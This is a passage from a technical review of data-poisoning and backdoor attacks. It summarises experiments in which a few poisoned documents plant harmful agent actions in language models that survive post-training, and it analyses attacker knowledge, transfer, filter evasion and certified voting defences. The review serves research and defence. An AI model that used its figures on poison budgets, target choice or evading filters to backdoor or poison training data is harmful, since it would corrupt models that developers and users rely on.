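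The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker wrote 0.1%. Hu and colleagues tested triggers that occur naturally in some users' requests and triggers that the attacker has to insert into text the agent reads. The table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

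| Model | Natural trigger, 32 tries | Natural trigger, one try | Inserted trigger, 32 tries | Inserted trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise figures from running each request 32 times and counting a success if the agent took the harmful action at least once. They argue that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which user is affected. If the attacker has one chance against one person, the relevant figures for the largest model are 50.9% and 1.8%.

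Only 10.5% of requests with the inserted trigger set off the backdoor at least once in 32 tries. If every such request had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the figure would have been about 44%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small set of requests.

Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the test requests, which also differed. Hu and colleagues tested the natural trigger on requests to which the planted action could seem a plausible response. They tested the inserted trigger on unrelated tasks, after removing any that might prompt the action by themselves.

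The evidence that a backdoor can survive clean post-training is much stronger. With the natural trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. Models trained without poison never took the action. After post-training, poisoned models took it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. None of the post-training taught the model anything about the trigger, so there was little to correct the link between the trigger and the action.

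These main experiments can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned records matters, because the corpus always had 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.1% was always about 500,000 short documents, and lowering the share lowered the number in proportion, so either could explain a weaker attack.

The lowest poisoning rate Hu and colleagues tried with the inserted trigger in this corpus was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model from a single training run at that rate, trying each request 32 times. The model took the harmful action at least once on 14 of 1,000 requests with the trigger (1.4%), and on none without it. At 20 times that poisoning rate, it did so on only 0.8% of requests with the trigger. Hu and colleagues attribute the decrease to chance variation between runs.

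They also report a few runs in which the corpus grew with the model, as in Souly and colleagues' design. Combined with the runs on 100 billion tokens, these give the following success rates for the inserted trigger over 32 tries, with one training run per figure:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
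|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

It is not yet known whether this attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. The figures in the last row should be similar if the number decides the outcome, and should fall from left to right if the share does. They do neither, most likely because of random variation, since each figure comes from a single run. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, success with the inserted trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs of the same 4-billion-parameter model.

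With the natural trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. So 250 documents can make a raw model produce gibberish, but they failed in all five runs that tried to plant an action lasting through post-training. Hu and colleagues used shorter documents, though, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680 in the earlier work. The 2,500 documents that produced the 1.4% therefore contained about as many tokens as 250 of the earlier ones. An attacker seems to need much more poisoned text to plant a harmful action than to produce gibberish, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of this is due to the behaviour and how much to post-training.

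### Why there is no single number

Fine-tuning experiments take little enough compute for researchers to map where an attack starts to work. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) used poisoned examples with no harmful answers to plant a backdoor that weakens a model's refusals. Success rose steeply and levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples. The threshold was about the same in datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Like Souly and colleagues, they added one clean refusal for every poisoned example, so this result also shows only that adding unrelated data did not weaken the attack. The open Llama models often went on to give harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after a word of agreement.

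In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a lower threshold for a simpler task. The models labeled prompts as harmless or as prompt injection attempts, and the backdoor made them label attacks as harmless. Lelle trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online and attach to a public model. The 546 clean examples stayed the same throughout. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 73% with 20 and 94% with 24.

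The threshold changed when Lelle varied almost any other setting. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model needed about 19 to reach that rate. Halving the adapter's rank, which limits how much it can learn, cut success with 25 examples from 100% to 53%, and using a different trigger cut it to 79%. These counts also understate the models' exposure to poison, because training went through every example five or six times, whereas Souly and colleagues used each fine-tuning example once.

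*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and that no attack succeeded with fewer than 750.

The thresholds in these experiments range from a handful of examples to several hundred. "Near-constant" describes the threshold only when the clean data grows and everything else stays the same. No single figure, including 250 documents, is a safe limit for developers or a guarantee of success for attackers across all attacks.

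Most of this evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, attack success rose with model size for both triggers, and the larger of Lelle's two Qwen models needed fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. To reconcile it with their own results, they suggest that more clean data may slightly weaken an attack while a larger model strengthens it, so the required number of poisoned examples stays about level when data and model size grow together.

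If that is right, a model that stays small while its training data grows might be somewhat harder to poison than the headline result suggests. Souly and colleagues tested at most 40 training tokens per parameter. The smallest model in Hu and colleagues' main experiments was trained on 167 per parameter, but they did not vary the size of that model's corpus to measure the effect.

Both groups also worked well below the scale of the largest commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, but they say they lack the pretraining budget to confirm it. They also note that many developers now add a middle stage of training on high-quality text, and that its effect on poisoning is unknown. Souly and colleagues' result covers a roughly 20-fold increase in both model size and training data, kept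 at the standard ratio. Applying it to a corpus of several trillion tokens requires assuming that the pattern holds for at least another tenfold increase in data.

### A theory of rare poison and strong triggers

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically model an attacker who wants to keep both the share of poisoned records, π, and the strength of the trigger, α, low. Trigger strength is the distance by which the trigger shifts an input. A stronger trigger is easier for the model to learn but also easier for people to see. Seddik and Seddik calculate how much stronger the trigger must become to keep the same success rate as the share of poisoned records falls.

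They study a model small enough to solve exactly. The clean data forms two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of the records in one class, shifts them by α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. The model's output for an input x is:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is a weighted sum of the input's measurements. The second depends only on the input's distance along a single direction, u, and grows with the square of that distance. The constant c shifts the result up or down. The sign of f(x) determines the class.

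Suppose the model has only the weighted sum. The poisoned records then tilt the weights w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π × α. An input with the trigger is shifted by α in the same direction, so the trigger changes the output by an amount proportional to π × α². An attacker with one hundredth as many poisoned records therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger to get the same effect.

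Now suppose the model uses the squared term, with u pointing along the trigger. This represents feature learning, in which a neural network develops its own internal detectors during training. The poison gives the detector a weight β proportional to π × α². When an input carries the trigger, the squared term multiplies this weight by another α², so the effect is proportional to π × α⁴. With 100 times fewer poisoned records, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger for the same effect, since 3.2⁴ is roughly 100. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes.

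The theory explains why a defender who reasons from simple linear models will underestimate attacks that use very little poison. Seddik and Seddik also trained models with and without the squared term on sets of 10,000 points, drawn from bell-shaped distributions fitted to standard image collections, and the results followed the predicted curves. With 1% poison and a moderate trigger based on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. The lowest poisoning rate in these tests was 1%, about 6,000 times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

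Seddik and Seddik overstate their result when they call it the theoretical counterpart of the finding that the required number of documents stays constant. Their formula uses the share of poisoned records, not their number, because the calculation assumes unlimited data. If an attacker keeps the same trigger and the same 250 documents while the corpus grows, the share falls, π × α⁴ falls with it, and the formula predicts a weaker attack. Between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained at the standard ratio, the share fell by a factor of 22, so under the formula the trigger would have had to become about 2.2 times stronger to keep the attack equally effective. They used the same trigger throughout and found that the attack did not weaken.

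The theory therefore implies that attacks with small shares of poisoned records are easier than people had assumed, but it doesn't derive a constant number of records. Seddik and Seddik leave training on limited data to future work, and any explanation of a constant number would have to include it. They also fixed u in the direction of the trigger to keep the calculation exact. When they let the model learn the direction, the result was fairly close to the trigger's direction, with 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap.

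### Why proved limits grow with the data

The experiments seem to conflict with the mathematical limits on poisoning. Under several of those limits, a learner can tolerate more poisoned records as the training set grows, and under the Lethal Dose Conjecture the tolerable number rises in proportion to the size of the set. But Souly and colleagues found that attacks succeeded with about the same number of poisoned records in corpora of very different sizes.

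These results are consistent, because the proofs describe the best possible defence, such as a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. If a developer divided a corpus among 1,001 models, 250 poisoned documents could reach at most 250 of them, and the other 751 would outvote them. With a corpus ten times larger, the developer could train ten times as many models of the same size, and the vote would withstand about ten times as many poisoned documents. But dividing the 260 billion tokens this way would leave each model only 260 million to train on, far too few for a useful language model. Developers instead train a single model on all the data, which doesn't provide this protection.

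The lack of a defence explains why attacks with so little poison can succeed, but not why extra clean data fails to weaken them. The most likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it gives the model almost no evidence that the trigger is meaningless. This is an inference from the experiments taken together, and none tested it directly.

The toy learner takes a majority vote within each group, so adding a billion clean records to other groups doesn't change its output on inputs with the trigger. In a real network, training on one group of inputs can also change the output on others, which may be why continued clean training can slowly erode a backdoor.

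If the inference is right, a constant number of poisoned documents should no longer be enough when the trigger occurs often enough in ordinary text. Suppose one clean document in ten million contains the trigger by chance. A corpus of ten million documents then has about one counterexample, which 250 poisoned documents easily outweigh, but a corpus of ten billion has about 1,000. At that scale the attacker would have to add more poisoned documents as the corpus grew, and a fixed share would again better describe how many are needed. The same should hold for a false claim about a well-known subject, since a larger corpus contains more documents with the correct facts.

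Tan and colleagues come closest to testing the inference. They found similar thresholds for common and rare trigger words, but this may not count against the inference, because the word always stood in the same position in the request. Even a common word would seldom appear there in clean data, so it may have been a rare trigger. A proper test would vary how often the whole trigger occurs in the clean data and measure how many poisoned documents the attack needs.

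## What the attacker knows

An attacker who can poison only a fixed number of records needs knowledge to choose them well. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) measured how much careful selection helps when planting clean-label backdoors with 500 poisoned images. With one type of trigger on CIFAR-10, randomly picked images gave a success rate of 11%. The rate rose to 47% when the attacker used a separate pretrained network to pick them, even though the victim used a different type of network. The gain varied widely with the dataset and the trigger. On road-sign photographs, the success rate for the same type of trigger rose only from 6.7% to 7.5%, while the rate for another type rose from 27% to 55%.

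### The separate items of knowledge

An attacker can have some of the following items and lack others:

1. The clean data. The attacker may have the actual training set, a sample of similar records, or only a rough idea of what it contains. If the toy learner's group has three clean records and the attacker knows this, four poisoned ones are enough. An attacker who knows only that the group has at most 100 must add 101 to be sure.
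2. The architecture, meaning the type of network and the arrangement of its layers. With this, the attacker can build a similar model and work out which changes to a record would have the most effect.
3. The starting weights. If the victim retrains only the last layer of a public network, the attacker can find out in advance how the victim's model will represent every image, as in Shafahi and colleagues' single-image attack.
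4. The training procedure and its random seed. The procedure includes the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and any random cropping or flipping of images. The seed fixes the random choices, such as the order of the records. An attacker who knows all this can rehearse the attack and stop adding poison once it works.
5. The defence. An attacker who knows how a filter works can avoid spending the budget on records that the filter would remove.
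6. The inputs that the model will later meet. An attacker who has the exact photograph to be misread can tailor every poisoned record to it.

Gradient-based attacks need a model to calculate how small changes to a record would change the training result. Targeted attacks usually need the target input as well. Simple backdoors need neither, as in Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition and Hu and colleagues' attack on language models. An attacker who invents a trigger also knows, without seeing the clean data, that the trigger almost never appears in it.

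Attackers can also learn more as they go, by querying a model or watching a learner during training. Cinà and colleagues note that most poisoning attacks described as black-box don't rely on queries. The attacker instead trains a substitute for the victim's model, and doing so requires some knowledge of the data or the model.

### Why "white-box" and "black-box" are unreliable labels

Strictly, a white-box attacker knows all six items, a grey-box attacker knows some, and a black-box attacker knows none. Few attackers in published papers fit either extreme, and researchers often give similar attackers different names.

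*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attacker who knows the clean data, the architecture, the training procedure and the target, but not the victim's random initial weights. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "grey-box" for nearly the same attacker, who has the training set and knows the architecture but not the weights.

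Das and colleagues use "white-box" and "black-box" mainly to describe an attacker's access rather than knowledge. Their white-box attacker builds the model and controls its training, while their black-box attacker can only insert data. The black-box attacker might still know a great deal about the rest of the dataset.

### The FAIL model

*Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to replace these labels with a list. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Features are the measurements that a learner uses, such as whether a phone app asks to read the user's contacts, and the attacker may know only some of them. Algorithm covers knowledge of the learner, and instances covers knowledge of the training records. Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can change, so it describes access rather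 than knowledge.

The list is useful because some parts of a real system can be secret while others are public. A commercial malware detector, for example, may have a well-known architecture but train on private data and use some features that the company never discloses. Suciu and colleagues also point out that two earlier papers on evasion attacks both had "black-box" attackers, but one attacker knew every feature and the other had only the raw data.

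They then ran a clean-label targeted attack while hiding one item at a time. In one test, the attacker wanted an image network to misread a chosen CIFAR-10 photograph and could use up to 64 poisoned images. In the other, the attacker wanted an Android malware detector to pass a chosen malicious app and could add up to 425 poisoned apps, about 0.5% of the training set. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the victim's model, excluding those the attacker abandoned after they failed in rehearsal.

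| What the attacker lacked | Image network | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Some features | 63% (39% hidden) | 12% (40% hidden) |
| Most features | 71% (66% hidden) | 3% (80% hidden) |
| The exact learner (two versions) | 65% and 67% | 33% and 35% |
| Part of the training set | 68% (30% missing) | 27% (90% missing) |

Hiding information from the attacker barely protected the image network. Each figure comes from only 100 targets, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The hidden features were also just the edges of the pictures, which probably matter less than the middle. Hiding features was by far the most effective measure for the malware detector.

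Attackers with incomplete knowledge also overestimated their success. With 80% of the malware features hidden, the attack worked on the attacker's own model 79% of the time but on the real detector only 3% of the time. An attacker in this position can't learn how many records the attack needs by testing it on their own model. Even the fully informed attacker on the image network expected a 78% success rate and got 70%. Suciu and colleagues attribute this difference to the training software, which randomly changed the order of the records.

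Full knowledge doesn't make up for poor access. In another test, the attacker tried to mislead a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker knew everything about the system but could influence it only by posting tweets, not by altering the official databases it also used. The attack succeeded 6% of the time.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a surrogate model, design poisoned records against it, and hope that they also work on the victim's model. This approach, called transfer, often works because networks trained on similar data tend to respond to similar patterns, so a change that misleads one may mislead another.

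Suppose the attacker changes a record by a small step of size ε in the direction that helps most on the surrogate. The benefit on the victim's model is then roughly:

benefit = ε × |g| × cos θ

Here |g| is the benefit per unit of change in the best direction for the victim, and θ is the angle between that direction and the best one for the surrogate. With full knowledge the angle is zero, so the benefit is ε × |g|. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), a study of attacks on radio receivers, uses this maximum as an upper bound on what a surrogate can achieve. The attacker gets half the maximum benefit at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees, where adding more poison of the same kind doesn't help. A victim with a large |g| is easy to influence, so even a poor surrogate may be good enough.

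Transfer fails when the surrogate and the victim rely on different features. In the malware test, the surrogate used only a fifth of the features, so a change that looked effective to the attacker had little influence on the real detector.

Several studies report that backdoors transfer well. *Silent Killer* (2023) tested a clean-label backdoor with every surrogate-victim pairing of three network types, and it consistently beat an earlier method when the victim's type was unknown. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varied the surrogate's architecture and optimiser, and reports that the backdoor still transferred. The paper notes that an attacker who supplies data usually can't see how the buyer trains on it.

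Indiscriminate attacks can transfer too. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023), poison made with one network type lowered accuracy on five others. The surrogate most like the victim isn't necessarily the best one. In *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), poison designed on a small three-layer network did more damage to larger networks than poison designed on larger surrogates. The paper suggests that a model with fewer weights may be easier to optimise against. Souri and colleagues point out, however, that indiscriminate attacks on modern networks often alter a large share of the training data. Their good transfer is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker who can change only a few records could achieve.

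Attackers can also design poison against several surrogate models at once, so that it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one. Goldblum and colleagues consider this realistic when victims adapt public networks, because only a limited number are in common use. The attacker can collect the popular ones and make poisoned records that work on all of them.

### Retesting published attacks

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced four well-known attacks in settings close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time. Each result comes from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets. Feature collision, from Shafahi and colleagues, places a poisoned image beside the target in the network's internal space. Convex polytope, from Zhu's 2019 paper, surrounds the target there with several poisoned images. The other two are clean-label backdoors,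 and in the hidden-trigger version the poisoned images don't visibly contain the trigger.

| Attack | Near-original setting | Usual training methods | ResNet-18 victim | Network unknown to attacker | Target photo mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 16% | 40% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 86% | not tested |
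| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 2% | not tested |

"Usual training methods" means a common optimiser and randomly cropped and flipped images. For convex polytope, the appendix gives 12% and the main text 19%. The clean-label backdoor has the same 86% in two columns because its original test already used different networks to design and test the poison.

Not knowing the victim's network doesn't explain the whole drop in the "unknown" column. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the attacker designed the poison on an old type of network and the victim used ResNet-18. But the rate was also only 4% in a separate test with ResNet-18 victims, where the attacker apparently did know the network, so this victim was hard for the method to poison. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 18% of the time when the attacker apparently knew the network and 2% when the attacker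 didn't, so not knowing the network did seem to reduce its success.

An attacker who wants a model to misread a particular car has photographs of it, but not the exact picture that a camera will take next month. Just mirroring the target photograph to simulate this gap in knowledge cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) tries to fix this weakness by designing poison for varying views of an object. It reports higher success, including on network types that the attacker didn't know.

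Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a common benchmark, in which the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In its main CIFAR-10 test, the victim adapts an existing network using 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The strongest attack was Bullseye Polytope, an improved version of convex polytope. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's network and 8.5% when the victim used another type. On a harder image collection, the same difference in networks reduced its success from 100% to 10.5%. The two backdoors succeeded at most 10% of the time, whether or not the attacker knew the network.

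When victims trained their networks from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned, Witches' Brew had the highest success rate, at 26%. No other attack exceeded 3%. The 26% is an average over three network types, and the attacker knew only one of them.

The tests also showed that the percentage of data poisoned can be a poor measure of the attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%.

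These low success rates are for attacks published by 2020. Souri and colleagues later strengthened targeted attacks and backdoors by using an image generator to create better starting pictures. They report success even when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network.

Xu and colleagues re-examined the Witches' Brew method to see how much success varied between attacks. Each attack poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 to get one of 100 aeroplane photographs misclassified as one of the nine other classes. The average success rate over all 900 attacks was 79%, far above the benchmark's 26%. One likely reason is that the attacker always knew the victim's network type. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight repetitions, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

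An attacker who has the clean data can estimate which targets will be easy to attack. Xu and colleagues trained many models without poison and recorded how often each one classified a photograph correctly during training. For photographs that the models often got wrong, attacks succeeded 94% of the time on average. For photographs that they nearly always got right, the average was as low as 47%, depending on which wrong label the attacker wanted. An attacker who doesn't mind which photograph the model misclassifies can choose an easy one, and a defender can use the same measurements to decide which inputs to protect.

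### How much knowledge to assume

One argument for assuming a fully informed attacker is that secrets are hard to keep. Many victims use standard architectures and public weights, which an attacker can guess, and an employee can leak the rest. In Suciu and colleagues' test on images, concealing the architecture barely helped the defender. Cryptographers similarly design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key.

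The other argument is that if a defence is proven to work against an attacker who knows everything, the proof still holds after a leak. If researchers have tested a defence only against ill-informed attackers, it may have succeeded because of what those attackers didn't know. Cinà and colleagues therefore consider the white-box setting particularly helpful for evaluating defences, although they accept that it doesn't always represent practical cases.

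A defender can still rely on some secrets, such as the random sample of records in Gao and colleagues' simplest defence. If the defender draws the sample after the attacker has submitted the poison, the sample cannot leak beforehand. Such random choices are much like a cryptographic key. The architecture is a less reliable secret because it stays in use for a long time and many people know it.

Critics, including Suciu and colleagues, reply that assuming such a powerful attacker gives a misleading picture of practical risk. Suciu and colleagues also note that most security-critical systems use proprietary models. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) calls the usual assumption about the attacker's knowledge potentially too strong, even for attackers who can change only the training data. Bullseye Polytope shows how much this assumption can exaggerate the risk.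 A company that planned for an 85% success rate, when its likely attackers could manage 8.5%, might give up a useful source of data for little benefit.

Both sides are right about different questions. To certify or stress-test a defence, researchers should assume that the attacker knows everything except fresh random choices. To estimate how often attacks will succeed in practice, they should assume only what a stranger, supplier or insider would plausibly know, and test several versions of that assumption because it is a guess. In the malware results, hiding features from the attacker cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 12% or less, so it is worth doing. But it offers no guarantee, because the rate returns to 50% if the attacker discovers those features.

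Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the attacker's worst case, the inputs that are hardest to poison. That is the right test for a claim that an attack works on any input. For a defender who must protect every input, the worst case is an attacker who targets the input that is easiest to poison.

### Two attackers with the same budget

Suppose two attackers can each add 250 documents to a training corpus but can't remove any. One knows the distribution of the clean text, including how often each subject and claim appears. The other knows only what any web user knows.

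As with differences in access, an attack that works for a weaker attacker also works for a stronger one. If the publisher can plant a backdoor with 250 documents containing an invented trigger, so can the informed attacker. A proof of robustness against the informed attacker also covers the publisher, who knows less.

The informed attacker may succeed where the publisher fails. For example, the attack behind the Lethal Dose Conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution. Even if the conjecture is true, a publisher with the same number of documents might not be able to defeat the learner.

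The 2008 attack on the SpamBayes filter worked whether or not the attacker had a sample of the victim's legitimate mail. Goldblum and colleagues explain that an attacker with a sample can fill the poisoned emails with words from it. An attacker without one can use words from a dictionary, but many of those will never appear in the victim's mail, so the attacker may need to send longer emails, or more of them, to have the same effect.

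The informed attacker's advantage is largest when the poisoned documents have to outweigh clean ones. Suppose both attackers want a model to give a wrong opening year for some small museum, and don't mind which one. The informed attacker can pick a museum that only two documents mention and have all 250 poisoned documents state the same false date. The publisher can search the web for an obscure museum, but can't tell how many pages about it the developer collected and kept after removing duplicates and filtering. If the corpus contains 400 correct documents about that museum, 250 poisoned ones may not be enough.

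## What the defender can inspect, filter and certify

A developer who collects 250 poisoned documents can remove suspicious records before training, use a training method that limits how much any one record affects the model, or test the finished model and retrain if something looks wrong. A number of poisoned records that is enough to attack ordinary training may be too small against any of these defenses, so a threat model that leaves out the defender's response can't establish how many records an attacker needs.

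*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups defences into the same three stages. The defences it lists for use after training need the model's weights and a small set of clean data, which not every defender has.

### Who moves last

The attacker has to place the poison before training starts, so the defender acts last. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' experiments, thinks this gives defenders an advantage because they can recheck both the data and the trained model.

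Research on defences usually assumes that the attacker knows the defence in advance and designs the poison to get past it. The defender still acts last, but has less of an advantage because they can only apply the defence the attacker planned for.

Suppose a company has time for only one of two checks on its training emails. One looks at the wording and the other at the sending address. The attacker can write emails that pass either check, but none that pass both. If the attacker knows which check the company will run, the attack always succeeds. If the company can wait for the emails, work out which kind it has received and then pick the check, the attack always fails. In general, whoever responds to the other side's choice does at least as well as they would by choosing first:

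max over D′ of (min over defences of damage) ≤ min over defences of (max over D′ of damage)

On the left the defender responds to the poisoned data D′, and on the right the attacker responds to the defence. A real defender has difficulty working out which kind of poison D′ contains. The defender's advantage may also last only one round, since a developer who uses the same check on next year's data gives the attacker time to learn about it.

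### Filtering out unusual records

The most common way to clean a dataset is to discard the records that look least like the rest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage an indiscriminate attacker can still do after such a filter. Their attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and can add records but not change existing ones. The number of poisoned records is ε times the number of clean ones.

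The defender's filter discards a record if it lies too far from the average of its class, measured either directly or along the line that joins the two class averages. The defender then trains a linear classifier on the remaining records.

To get the bound, start with the model's average loss on new data, which is close to its average loss on the clean training records if there are enough of them. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses of the poisoned records that passed the filter can only raise the total. Training picks the model with the lowest total, so the total for any other model is at least as high. And for any one model, the worst the attacker can do is to spend the whole budget on copies of the surviving record that this model fits worst. This gives:

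loss after the attack ≤ average clean loss + ε × (largest loss from one record that passes the filter)

The defender can calculate the right-hand side for any model and keep the smallest result. The formula resembles the limit that Suya and colleagues proved for linear models, except that here the filter determines which records the attacker can use. If the average clean loss is 0.03, ε is 0.3 and no record that passes the filter has a loss above 0.2, the bound is 0.09, which for this type of loss means an error rate of at most 9%. If a record with a loss of 5 could pass, the bound would be 1.53, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

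The bound is approximate because it assumes that the training records represent new data well and that the filter doesn't discard clean records the model needs. It also requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training can get stuck, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Since the calculation uses the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues intend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing the safety of a deployed system.

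They first tested a filter that was given the true class averages. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the attacker added poisoned records equal to 30% of the clean ones. No attack they tried raised the error rate above 4%, and the bounds were 7% and 10%. Biggio and colleagues had done much more harm to a digit classifier with a single image, but that classifier had no filter.

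The same filter failed on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews. With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether the writer liked the film. An attacker can use these words to build reviews that pass the filter and still mislead the classifier.

No real defender knows the true class averages. When the filter used averages estimated from the poisoned data, the error rate at 30% poison rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. Both datasets were still safe at 5% poison or less.

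A filter can let through more extreme forgeries if it calculates its centre from data that includes them. For example, suppose 70 honest readings are all 50, another 30 are forged, and the filter rejects anything more than 40 away from the centre. If the filter uses the true centre, 50, the forged readings can be no higher than 90, and the mean of all 100 readings can reach 62. If it uses the mean of all submitted readings, the forged readings raise the centre, so readings of 107 pass and the overall mean reaches about 67.

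*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five types of filter against an attacker who designs the poison to get past them. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class before a linear model was trained on the rest. With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

On IMDB, 3% is 750 poisoned reviews, and a filter that discards 5% of each class removes nearly 1,300 reviews. That would have been enough to remove most of the poison if the poisoned reviews had looked stranger than the genuine ones, but they didn't. The filters remove records that stand out, and poisoned records can resemble clean ones as a group yet still do damage because they all push the model the same way.

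The filters may still have limited the damage. With the same budget and no filter, the best attack that Suya and colleagues tried on Enron raised the error rate by 31.9 points, compared with 21 here, though the two experiments are not directly comparable. These results are old and concern only linear models and indiscriminate attacks. Even so, a filter that catches every known attack in testing may miss one designed to evade it.

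### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The voting defence of Levine and Feizi, Deep Partition Aggregation, doesn't try to find the poisoned records. It limits how much each one can do:

1. Split the training set into k separate parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the record itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and assigned the image according to the remainder after dividing by k.
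2. Train one model on each part, without letting the models share any data.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

The rule in the first step depends only on a record's content, so inserting or removing a record changes exactly one part. If the defender assigned records to parts in order instead, an attacker could insert one record at the front and move every later record into a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random seed. Otherwise, a model's vote might change even though its data stayed the same.

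The certificate follows by counting. Each insertion or removal affects one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of changes that a prediction is sure to withstand is therefore:

(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 180 for "cat", 40 for "dog" and 30 spread across other classes. The gap is 140 votes, so 70 insertions or removals of training records could at most tie the vote at 110 each. The prediction therefore withstands 70 changes if ties go to "cat", but only 69 if they go to "dog". Replacing a record counts as a removal and an insertion, so a certificate for 70 changes covers 35 replaced records. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models withstands at most 125 changes.

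The proof holds for any poison and any attacker, including one who knows the data, the rule and the seeds. The defender counts the votes of models trained on the available data, without needing a clean copy. If that data is within 70 changes of the clean set, models trained on the clean set would have produced the same answer.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate can also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison. The defender calculates the certificate for the input as it arrives, with the trigger in it. If the certificate is large enough, the answer is the same as it would have been after clean training.

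The cost is that each model sees only 1/k of the data. More models can withstand more changes, but each one is less accurate, and inaccurate models agree less often. Levine and Feizi's results on three image collections show both effects:

| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
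| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
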